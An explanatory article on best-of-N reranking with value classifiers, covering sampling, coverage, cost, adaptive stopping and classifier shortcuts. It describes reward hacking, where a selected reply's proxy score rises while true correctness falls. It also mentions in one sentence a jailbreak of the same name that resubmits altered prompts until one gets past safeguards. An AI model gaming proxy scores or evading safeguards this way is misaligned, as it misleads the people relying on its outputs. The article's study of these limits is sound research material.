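# Best-of-N Reranking with Classifiers: Steering Language Models Toward Target Values

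## What best-of-N reranking is and where it came from

Best-of-N reranking steers what a language model writes without changing the model. A program draws N candidate outputs for the same prompt, scores each one for some property, and returns the one with the highest score. If the score measures harmlessness, honesty or adherence to a moral norm, the returned text should on average show more of that property than a single draw would. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call the method widely used. "Inference-time" means that the steering happens while a trained model is running. Papers also call the method BoN, sample-and-rank or, loosely, rejection sampling. "Best-of-N" is also the name of an unrelated attack, in which someone resubmits altered versions of a forbidden prompt until one gets past a model's safeguards.

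### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, write it as

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

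where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Take three possible next tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T=0.5$ they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, so a low temperature concentrates the choice on the favourite.

The program picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the ways a program can pick tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same reply every time and is no use for best-of-N. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. One different token early on changes the probabilities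 for everything after it, so a reply that begins with "Sure" will probably be very different from one that begins with "Sorry", even with the same model and prompt.

### Scorers, and the three steps

The scorer can be any program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. A value classifier estimates whether, or how strongly, a text has a property such as honesty or harmlessness, typically as a number between 0 and 1. A reward model's score usually has no fixed scale, and developers usually train the model on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to score or rank the candidates, so it needs no additional training. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) names two further options, the model's own confidence in its answer and a domain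 check, such as running a program against tests.

With a base model (the unchanged model that supplies the candidates) and a scorer $s$ in hand, the algorithm is short.

1. **Sampling.** For a prompt $x$, draw $N$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from the base model.
2. **Scoring.** Compute $s(x, y_i)$ for each candidate.
3. **Selection.** Return the candidate with the highest score, $y^* = \arg\max_i s(x, y_i)$.

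With $N=1$ there is nothing to choose between, and the output is simply the base model's.

Suppose a user skipped his sister's recital to watch football and asks for help writing a message saying he was ill. The program samples four replies, and a classifier scores each one for honesty.

| Candidate | What the reply does | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Writes the message, with a fever and a doctor's appointment | 0.06 |
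| B | Declines in one sentence and offers nothing else | 0.74 |
| C | Suggests owning up, and drafts a short apology | 0.91 |
| D | Drafts "I wasn't really up to going out that night" | 0.58 |

The program returns C. If it had drawn only once, the user might as easily have received A. If all four draws had been variations on the fever lie, the program would have returned the highest-scoring lie, because it can only choose from what the base model has produced.

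### The score and the thing itself

Candidate D contains no plainly false sentence, but its whole purpose is to mislead the sister. A classifier that learned honesty mainly from examples of false statements might well give D 0.95, and the system would then send it. The proxy score, which is the number the scorer reports, would then fail to reflect the true value, which is the property people wanted. The three steps use only the proxy score, so choosing the highest score favours the true value only to the extent that the two are correlated.

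Welleck and colleagues build this gap into their formalism. They start from the user's own measure of what is acceptable, which is generally unknown. A reward function is a proxy for that measure, and a learned scoring function is a proxy for the reward. With honesty, for example, what matters is that the sister isn't deceived. Human labellers' verdicts on honesty stand in for that, and the classifier predicts the verdicts. Errors can enter at either step. Ramesh and Huang describe a practical form of the same problem, in which a judge rates answers highly even though they subtly break a requirement of the task.

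The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three base models and a general-purpose reward model as scorer. They had 512 stored responses for each of 1,319 test problems. As N grew, the average score of the selected response kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. Someone who watched only the score would have seen steady improvement. The decline could be detected because mathematics problems have an answer key, which honesty and kindness lack.

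### How it differs from its neighbours

Prompting with an instruction such as "be honest" changes the input, which shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. Best-of-N leaves the probabilities alone and chooses among the results, and a developer can combine it with prompting.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and most of the work happens before deployment. Best-of-N needs no further training of the base model but must generate N replies to every prompt. The same reward model can be used for either method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes best-of-N as using it "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". Because best-of-N leaves the weights unchanged, it works for people who have no access to them. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to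 adapt another company's model to its drivers' preferences but can use the model only through an online interface. The manufacturer only needs to sample replies and score them.

Guided decoding changes next-token probabilities during generation to favour some property. It generally needs the logits, which many commercial interfaces don't provide, and its scorer often has to assess unfinished text. A best-of-N scorer assesses the finished reply. This is especially important when scoring for values, because a reply that opens by describing a lie may go on to advise against it.

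A filter either passes or blocks an output. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with classifiers meant to detect dangerous inputs and outputs, especially about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a filter can't rank an excellent reply above a merely permissible one. Plain best-of-N can, but it always returns a reply, even if all the candidates are bad. Developers can combine the two by discarding candidates below a threshold and ranking the rest.

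### From translation to WebGPT

Reranking is older than large language models. By the early 2000s, machine translation researchers were generating a list of likely translations for each sentence and reordering it with a second model, which used information that was too awkward or took too much computation to use during the search. Chatbot researchers took up reranking in the following decade, largely because neural chatbots kept giving bland replies such as "I don't know".

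Meena, the Google chatbot that Adiwardana and colleagues presented in 2020, is an early example of best-of-N reranking in a form close to today's. For each turn, it sampled 20 candidate replies at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the one to which the model itself gave the highest probability, without using a classifier. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the team averaged the two percentages to measure quality. Sampling 20 candidates instead of one raised that average by about ten points. Sampling 400 led to replies that made less sense than those from 20, which suggests that probability was a useful proxy for quality only up to a point. A sample of scored replies in the paper may show why. When asked why it liked the ocean, the model produced one candidate about snorkelling and studying marine biology in Hawaii, but the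 top-ranked reply was about liking the beach because "it doesn't have anything in it".

Meena also used a classifier to remove potentially sensitive or toxic candidates and a hand-written rule to remove repetitive ones. It therefore had both parts of value-based reranking, a classifier and a ranking step, but it ranked candidates by probability and used the classifier only as a filter. Later dialogue systems, including Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow, used scores for safety and rule-following to help choose a reply.

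The other ingredient, a scorer that learns from human preferences, came from work on summarisation. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries. The following year Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, carried the approach over to answering questions with a web browser. They first fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate people who were using a text-based browser to research questions, most of them from a Reddit forum. Then they collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on roughly 16,000 of them. The scores have a definite meaning. If answers $a$ and $b$ score $r_a$ and $r_b$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $a$ is

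$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_a - r_b))}$$

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

At answer time, the team sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on model size, and returned the one the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model to change the weights, won only 58% of such comparisons, and adding it to best-of-N brought no significant benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-N may have done better because 64 attempts use more computation than one, and because the web is unpredictable, so it helps to try many searches and judge afterward which ones were useful.

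The 68% figure is the most relevant here because the same model wrote the answers on both sides and only the selection differed. The paper's better-known result, that people preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time, reflects both imitation and selection. The answers were also selected for a fairly mundane property, a blend of factual accuracy, coherence and usefulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, WebGPT gave true answers 75% of the time and outperformed plain GPT-3. But plain GPT-3 had no browser, so the comparison shows little about how reranking alone affects truthfulness.

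### Where laboratories use it now

Most of what laboratories have disclosed about learned scorers concerns benchmark results. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using a learned scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 independent samples. The post adds that this parallel sampling was not available in the deployed model. A few months later, Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* quotes the fine print of the Claude 4 announcement, in which an "internal scoring model" again selects the best sample. The article complains that users could not access the version that produced those scores.

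The Claude Sonnet 4.5 announcement reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. This method scored 82.0%, compared with 77.2% without the extra sampling. Because the tests and the scoring model were used together, the scoring model's share of that gain is unknown. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a similar method for the company's coding agent, in which a critic model trained for the purpose chose among five attempts and raised the success rate from 60.6% to 66.4%. OpenHands found the trained critic more effective than prompting an existing model to rerank the attempts.

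There is less evidence about deployed products. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel test-time compute. That could mean best-of-N with a learned scorer, but it could equally mean a majority vote or a final pass that merges several drafts.

Laboratories also sample and select when they make training data. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model generates several responses to each query, a selection function picks the best, and developers fine-tune the model on the selected responses. The model then answers each query with a single sample, so no computation goes to discarded candidates when people use it. The selection function does not have to be learned. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for physical-world agents, the developers sampled four reasoning attempts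 per query and kept only those whose final answer passed a correctness check.

This work does use safety classifiers, but to filter responses rather than rank them. The reports on two of NVIDIA's open models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), both describe a classifier that screens responses for safety before they enter the fine-tuning data. Such a filter keeps both exemplary and barely acceptable responses, so it shifts the data toward the best responses much less than ranking would.

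None of these accounts describes a deployed assistant that drafts several replies, ranks them with a value classifier and sends the user the top-ranked one. Laboratories may do this without disclosing it. In the uses they do disclose, learned scorers choose among answers to coding and science problems, and safety classifiers flag, block or filter content.

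## Sampling the candidates: diversity, number and cost

Best-of-N can return a good reply only if the pool of candidates contains one. The chance of that depends on how the program draws the candidates and how many it draws.

### Coverage

Take one prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that a single draw has the target property. A draw lacks the property with probability $1-p$. The draws are independent, so all $N$ of them lack it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Coverage, the probability that at least one candidate has the property, is therefore

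$$C_N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With eight draws and $p = 0.2$, coverage is $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%. With $p = 0.01$ it is only 8%.

| Chance per draw | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 83% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 28% | 72% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 12% |

When $p$ is small, reaching 95% coverage takes roughly $3/p$ draws, or about 300 for $p = 0.01$. Coverage is only an upper limit on the success rate, since the scorer still has to pick the good candidate out of the pool. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports a large gap between the two on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With enough samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, coverage reached 98%, but choosing the most common answer solved only about 43% of the problems.

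### Why averages mislead

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average success rate over many prompts overestimates coverage. Suppose a model writes an honest reply 40% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the rest. Its average rate is 20%, which gives 83% coverage at N = 8. The actual coverage is about 49%, because it is 98% on the first half of the prompts and zero on the others.

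Iyengar found this effect in the MATH data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 27% of the problems on an average try. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have given 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Each extra try reduces the chance that a single problem stays unsolved by the same factor, but the average over a mixed set falls much more slowly because hard problems make up a growing share of those still unsolved.

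The same is probably true of values. A model may respond harmlessly to nearly all everyday prompts but to hardly any that come with a clever pretext. An average harmlessness rate of 95% is then little help in choosing N for the difficult prompts. Iyengar proposes labelling a small pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples for each of a set of tasks, and using a program to estimate the full distribution of success rates from it. A planner that used such pilots divided its budget among samples, models and checks. On each benchmark, some version of the planner came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark.

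### Temperature and cut-off rules

An operator can also change the distribution each candidate is drawn from. Raising the temperature flattens the next-token probabilities. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, the most likely token falls from 67% at $T=1$ to 51% at $T=2$, while the least likely rises from 9% to 19%. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at a given point, and a high temperature raises their combined probability too.

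Operators therefore usually cut off the tail. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set share. At a share of 0.9 and $T=1$, it would drop the third token in the example, since the other two already reach 91%. Min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, so it is stricter when the top token's probability is high. With the fraction at 0.1, the cut-off is 9% when the top token has 90%, and 1% when it has 10%.

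For best-of-N, diversity is useful mainly where it raises a low $p$. Suppose a higher temperature lowers $p$ from 0.6 to 0.5 on an easy prompt but raises it from 0.01 to 0.05 on a hard one. That looks like a bad trade with a single draw, but with eight draws, coverage stays above 99% on the easy prompt and rises from 8% to 34% on the hard one.

It is less clear whether any sampling rule reliably delivers that trade. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported better quality and diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes this. In its human evaluation, min-p had no advantage over top-p or basic sampling in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. Min-p outperformed the others in some high-temperature conditions, but quality and diversity scores there were lower than at $T=1$, so an operator could do better by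 lowering the temperature.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, argue that the trouble comes from the model's probabilities rather than the choice of cut-off. They took unfinished texts, tried many possible next tokens, let the model complete each version, and had an LLM judge whether the result was valid. Many valid tokens ranked far down the list, mixed in with invalid ones, so a loose cut-off admits invalid tokens and a strict one discards valid ones. Raising the temperature moves much of the probability into the invalid tail. The losses also compound, so a rule that keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps keeps only 12% of the valid texts. The team found these problems across 14 models, and larger models ranked valid tokens only slightly better.

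### Post-training narrows the pool

Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked to name a random city. Researchers call this mode collapse. Much of it comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers also release intermediate versions. They sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think models, which first train on reasoning traces from two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage and ended with 38% of it. The Instruct models, which train on a broader mix, lost 38% at the same stage and another 23% in training on preference pairs, and ended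 with 34%. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

The wording stayed as varied as before or became more varied, so a pool can look diverse and still contain one answer phrased sixteen ways. By one measure, 16 samples from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 different replies, and 16 from the final models contained about 1.8.

The Think models' largest drops in diversity were 78% on a set of prompts about contested topics and 79% on TruthfulQA, both directly relevant to value-based selection. The replies on contested topics still contradicted one another, but Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

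Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of single attempts right and the Think model 93%, yet with 16 attempts every model found the right answer to 94–97% of the problems. Post-training raised $p$ but left the share of problems solved within 16 attempts about the same. Low diversity does no harm when the model's usual answer is good, but if that answer is a polite evasion, a hundred more samples will mostly be evasions too.

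### Getting variety back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot fix the collapse. In one test, they switched off the Think models' written reasoning, which recovered almost no diversity and lowered accuracy. That test is fairly narrow, and varying the prompt is a more common approach. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including using random strings as seeds and writing prompts in several languages. In the recital example, the program could add a different instruction to each draw, such as "suggest owning up" or "decline and explain why", instead of relying on chance to produce those replies.

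Verbalized sampling asks the model for several replies at once, each with a probability. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), human annotators tend to prefer familiar text, so preference training pushes a model toward its most typical reply, and asking for a distribution of replies avoids this. A best-of-N system could ignore the probabilities and score every reply. However, the replies would no longer be independent, so the coverage formula would no longer apply exactly.

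The evidence for verbalized sampling is mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request to list all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, verbalized sampling was slightly ahead, 94% to 92%. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that, in story writing, neither brainstorming first nor asking for several varied stories in one conversation closed the diversity gap between instruction-tuned and base models. Larger instruction-tuned models were mostly less diverse than smaller ones.

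Developers can also train models for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* and *PRISM* (2026) describe models that learn to produce different kinds of answer on demand. But this training changes the model's weights, which best-of-N is meant to avoid.

Candidates can also come from several models, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* trains a router that picks a model for each prompt. The gains can be smaller than expected. Iyengar mixed samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on MATH. Mixing would have added 5 points if the two models had failed independently, but it added only 1.6 because they largely failed on the same problems. Adding another model helps only if it does better on the prompts that the original model still fails after many tries. Assistants that learned from similar data and human preferences may well share moral blind spots too, which would make a mixed pool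 less varied than one would expect from the number of models.

### What a larger pool costs

Generating N candidates takes roughly N times the computation of generating one, plus N runs of the scorer. A small classifier adds little, but an LLM judge can double the total. Iyengar counts one judge call as equivalent to one generation, so best-of-16 is equivalent to generating 32 replies.

Waiting time need not grow in proportion to the number of replies, because a server can write many at once. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, explain that large pools are still slower because some replies may have to queue, the batch isn't finished until its longest reply is, and every extra sequence slows the others slightly. Memory is a harder limit. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, could fit 120 replies at once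 on a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. They put practical values of N at 4 to 128, but note that matching the best post-training methods may take 1,000 to 60,000.

Each extra draw improves the expected result by less than the one before. If we rank all the replies a model might give to a prompt by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, the expected rank of the best of N draws is $N/(N+1)$. That is 0.8 for four draws, 0.976 for 40 and 0.988 for 80, so going from 40 draws to 80 raises the expected rank by little more than one percentile. Even this small gain is in proxy score and may not reflect a gain in true value.

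### Choosing N as the replies come in

A fixed N draws as many replies for an easy prompt as for a hard one. The simplest alternative is to draw replies one at a time and return the first that scores above a threshold. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested this on Countdown, a number puzzle. With about two draws per puzzle, this method beat a majority vote that also stopped early, whatever the vote's budget. On programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted program succeeded about as often as using the full budget, while using 5–25% less. However, this method doesn't rank replies, so the user gets the first acceptable one even if the next would have been much better.

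Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, instead treat the decision as a problem from economics. Each box costs $c$ to open and contains a random prize $v$, and the player keeps the best one found. If the player knows how the prizes are distributed, the best strategy is to continue until some prize reaches the threshold $\tau$ at which one more box would gain, on average, exactly what it costs:

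$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-\tau,\,0)\big] = c$$

Suppose the payoff is the chosen candidate's rank, from 0 to 1, minus 0.005 for each draw. The left side then becomes $(1-\tau)^2/2$, which gives $\tau = 0.9$. One draw in ten exceeds this threshold, so the program makes ten draws on average and ends with an average rank of 0.95. Ordinary best-of-N needs 19 draws to reach the same average rank.

In practice, nobody knows the distribution beforehand. The algorithm of Kalayci and colleagues draws a minimum number of replies and fits a curve to the upper half of their scores. From this curve it estimates the 99th percentile for that prompt, which serves as the standard of quality, and sets a deliberately optimistic stopping threshold. It then keeps drawing replies and updating both values until the best reply clears the threshold. They tested it on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward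 models. Except when the quality target was lenient, it needed 15–35% fewer generations than a fixed N that reached the same quality.

It does this one reply at a time, though, so the user waits longer. Jacobson and colleagues allow only two batches. Their program scores the first batch and notes how long it took. If the best reply has rank $u$, a second batch of $N_2$ replies should improve on it by

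$$\frac{N_2}{N_2+1} - u + \frac{u^{N_2+1}}{N_2+1}$$

The expected gain from ten more replies is nearly four percentiles when $u = 0.9$ but only 0.2 when $u = 0.98$. The program draws the second batch if this gain is worth the predicted computation and delay, and it is less likely to do so after a slow first batch.

In simulations, this matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer generations. Perfect knowledge of the ranks would have saved 25%, and drawing one reply at a time could save at most 48.75%. When the simulation also penalized waiting heavily, the reduction in the combined penalty for generation and waiting was 28% on servers where delay grew in proportion to batch size, and close to zero where batch size made no difference. Nobody has yet shown the method working on a live server.

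Both methods score a reply relative to others to the same prompt, which is a problem when selecting for values. If nearly everything the model writes for a prompt is dishonest, a reply at the 99th percentile may be dishonest too, and the program will still accept it and stop. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) addresses this by letting annotators reject all the replies they see. The resulting reward model gives a score above zero to replies that people would probably accept. The program draws small batches and stops once a reply clears a threshold. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, a setting tuned for speed was over 22% faster on average than ordinary best-of-N, and one tuned for caution let through 70% fewer unacceptable replies. The cautious setting sometimes returns nothing, so a developer needs a fallback, such as passing the conversation to a person.

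### Dropping weak candidates early

A program can also save computation by not finishing every reply. Speculative rejection, the method of Sun and colleagues, works as follows.

1. Start far more replies than the GPU could hold if all of them ran to full length.
2. When memory is nearly full, score the unfinished replies with the reward model.
3. Drop a set fraction of them, those with the lowest scores, and continue the rest.
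4. Repeat until the surviving replies are complete, and return the one with the highest final score.

This relies on early scores predicting final ones. For a prompt asking how to hack into a bank account, a reply that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 partway and 8.19 at the end. One that opened by explaining how hackers begin scored −1.88 partway and −0.50 at the end. In another example, with 1,000 replies, an ideal cutoff applied after 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens and still kept the best reply.

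With one combination of language model and reward model, the rejection method used a single GPU to reach a reward that best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match. Some of that gap may come from the software, since the team built an efficient system for its own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function. Gains were smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama model, whose shorter replies left less time to reject candidates. Many assistant replies are short, so the 16-to-32 GPU figure probably overstates the savings for a chatbot.

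The method loses any reply that starts badly but ends well, such as one that describes a lie before advising against it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, discard candidates much earlier and use no reward model. Their program generates N replies until no two are identical, then lets each run for 20 more tokens. At every step it compares the model's internal activations across the replies and picks the reply closest to the rest. It then finishes only the reply it picked most often. With ten or more samples, this cut the memory that grows during generation by over 90% and roughly halved waiting time. Accuracy was similar to full best-of-N on most tasks and slightly worse on MATH.

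Agreement among samples is decent evidence that a mathematical answer is correct, but not that a draft is honest. If most of the drafts are heading for the fever excuse, the most typical draft is a lie. The method finds a model's consensus with little computation, but steering toward a value often means going against that consensus. It also needs the model's internal activations, which commercial interfaces generally don't provide.

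### Selecting block by block

A program can replace weak candidates with new branches from strong ones, rather than only deleting them. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024) does this with chunk-level beam search. The method keeps $W$ partial replies, samples $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens for each, scores all $W \times K$ results and keeps the best $W$. It repeats this until the replies are complete, then returns the one with the highest score. With $W=1$, $K=N$ and no limit on $L$, this is ordinary best-of-N.

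Suppose a good reply consists of three blocks, and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. A whole reply is then good with probability 0.008, and best-of-16 has a coverage of 12%. If the program instead draws 16 versions of each block, and a perfect scorer picks a good one whenever there is one, the final reply is good with probability $(1-0.8^{16})^3$, or about 92%, for the same number of generated tokens.

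This assumes a perfect scorer, but most reward models are trained on complete replies, and here they would have to score fragments. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by using two small models, one tuned on human preferences and one not, and scoring each fragment by how much more probable it is under the tuned model. Guided by two 7-billion-parameter models, the search raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. The baseline was ordinary decoding, so the result doesn't show how much searching in blocks adds over best-of-N.

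Scoring also takes more computation. Zhou and colleagues used $W=K=4$ and blocks of five tokens in some experiments. With these settings, a 200-token reply takes 40 rounds and 640 scorings, compared with 16 for best-of-16, and the rounds must run one after another. Shorter blocks and more branches steer the text more strongly, but Zhou and colleagues warn that this can move it far from what the base model would write and over-optimise the score.

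## How value classifiers are built and what they get wrong

Drawing more candidates helps only if the scorer ranks good ones above bad ones. How well a value classifier does this depends on what its developers chose to measure, how they described it, whom they asked to label texts, and which texts they provided.

### From a value to a score

Developers must first pick a property to classify. If they want more than a single trait such as honesty, they often borrow a list from psychology. Schwartz's theory of basic human values describes broad goals that guide people across cultures, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Moral foundations theory traces differences in moral judgement to intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). *MoVa* (2025) gathers 13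 datasets built on these two theories and two other frameworks.

The next step is to write a definition of the target value. "Honest" could mean that a reply contains no false sentence, or that it doesn't try to mislead anyone. The evasive draft in the recital example meets only the first definition. Annotators then apply the written definition to example texts, and their verdicts become the training labels.

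A common design for the classifier itself is a fine-tuned encoder, a fairly small model that reads text but doesn't write it. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained one on about 45,000 labelled sentences to detect 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's list. The encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers $h$. For each value $k$, a final layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers, the logit $z_k$, and converts it into a probability:

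$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\big[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the annotators found the value in the sentence and 0 if they didn't. When $y=1$, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.3, so confident mistakes change the weights most.

A best-of-N program can rank replies by either the logit or the probability. The order is always the same, because the probability rises whenever the logit does. In the recital example, the honest reply's score of 0.91 corresponds to a logit of about 2.3, and the fever lie's 0.06 to about −2.8.

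A yes-or-no verdict also needs a threshold, and 0.5 is often a poor choice for rare values. Researchers usually measure such verdicts by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier has both high precision (most texts it accepts have the property) and a high true positive rate (it accepts most texts that have the property). In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) raised F1 on one pair of broad value categories from 0.41 to 0.57 just by tuning thresholds. Plain reranking needs no threshold, but filters and rules that stop sampling at the first acceptable reply need one.

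### Noise, bias and the wrong label

It helps to write a reply's score as a sum of three parts,

$$s = v + b + \varepsilon$$

where $v$ is the property that the label describes, $b$ is a systematic bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

Noise comes from careless annotators, or from an LLM judge that scores the same text differently on repeated runs. Averaging $k$ independent scores divides the variance of the noise by $k$. Averaging does not remove bias, such as extra points for length, because every run of the same judge shares it. Researchers test for a bias by changing only the suspected feature and scoring the text again.

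The label may also fail to capture the intended value, in which case $v$ itself is wrong. A classifier could then have perfect accuracy on its labels and still select the wrong replies.

In the Schwartz data, for example, annotators recorded whether each sentence presented a value as attained or constrained. Yeste and Rosso merged the two labels because they only wanted to know whether the value was present. A sentence celebrating safe streets and one complaining that nobody is safe any more can therefore both count as "security". That is reasonable for analysing news, but reranking replies with this score would select for replies that talk about a value, whether or not they act on it.

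### Shortcuts in Moral Stories

Classifiers can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) provides an early and unusually clear example. Crowd workers wrote 12,000 short stories for it, each with a norm, a situation, a person with an intention, and two actions that would fulfil that intention. One action respects the norm and the other breaks it, and each has a consequence. In one story, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on the leash for an hour or lets her run free, in which case she jumps on a pedestrian.

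The team trained RoBERTa, an encoder, to distinguish moral actions from immoral ones, a task where guessing is right half the time. They varied the encoder's input and tested it on three sets of stories: one with unfamiliar norms, one without the words that best predicted the answer, and one whose two actions were worded very similarly.

| Input | Unfamiliar norms | Telltale words controlled | Similar wording |
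|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Action and norm | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| All of these and the consequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The instructions told workers to avoid charged words such as "steal", but some words still appeared much more often in one kind of action than in the other, which explains part of the 0.84. Adding the norm helps for a better reason, since letting a dog run free is wrong here only because of the leash rule.

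The 0.99 in the last row is the least trustworthy result, although it looks like the best. Accuracy stayed at 98–99% when the classifier was given only the action and its consequence, without the norm, situation or intention. Workers tended to write happy endings for moral actions and unhappy ones for immoral actions, so the classifier could succeed by detecting sentiment. In a best-of-N system, such a classifier might give a reply a higher score for predicting a happy result. For example, the lie about the fever could score higher if it included a claim that the sister will feel much better.

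The test with similar wording is the closest to reranking, because candidates for the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Even there, 0.90 is probably optimistic for disputed questions, because the team left out controversial norms when choosing prompts for the writers.

### Four types of scorer

| Type | Input | To target a new value | Documented biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | Reply, sometimes with the conversation | New labels and retraining | Telltale words, dialect, identity terms |
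| Rule-conditioned classifier | Written rule and reply, often with the conversation | A new rule | Telltale words, sentiment of outcomes |
| Reward model | Prompt and reply | New comparisons and retraining | Length, lists, jargon, vagueness, flattery, dialect, identity terms, values of its base model |
| LLM judge | Instructions, prompt and one or more replies | New instructions | Order, length, formatting, vagueness, flattery, its own outputs |

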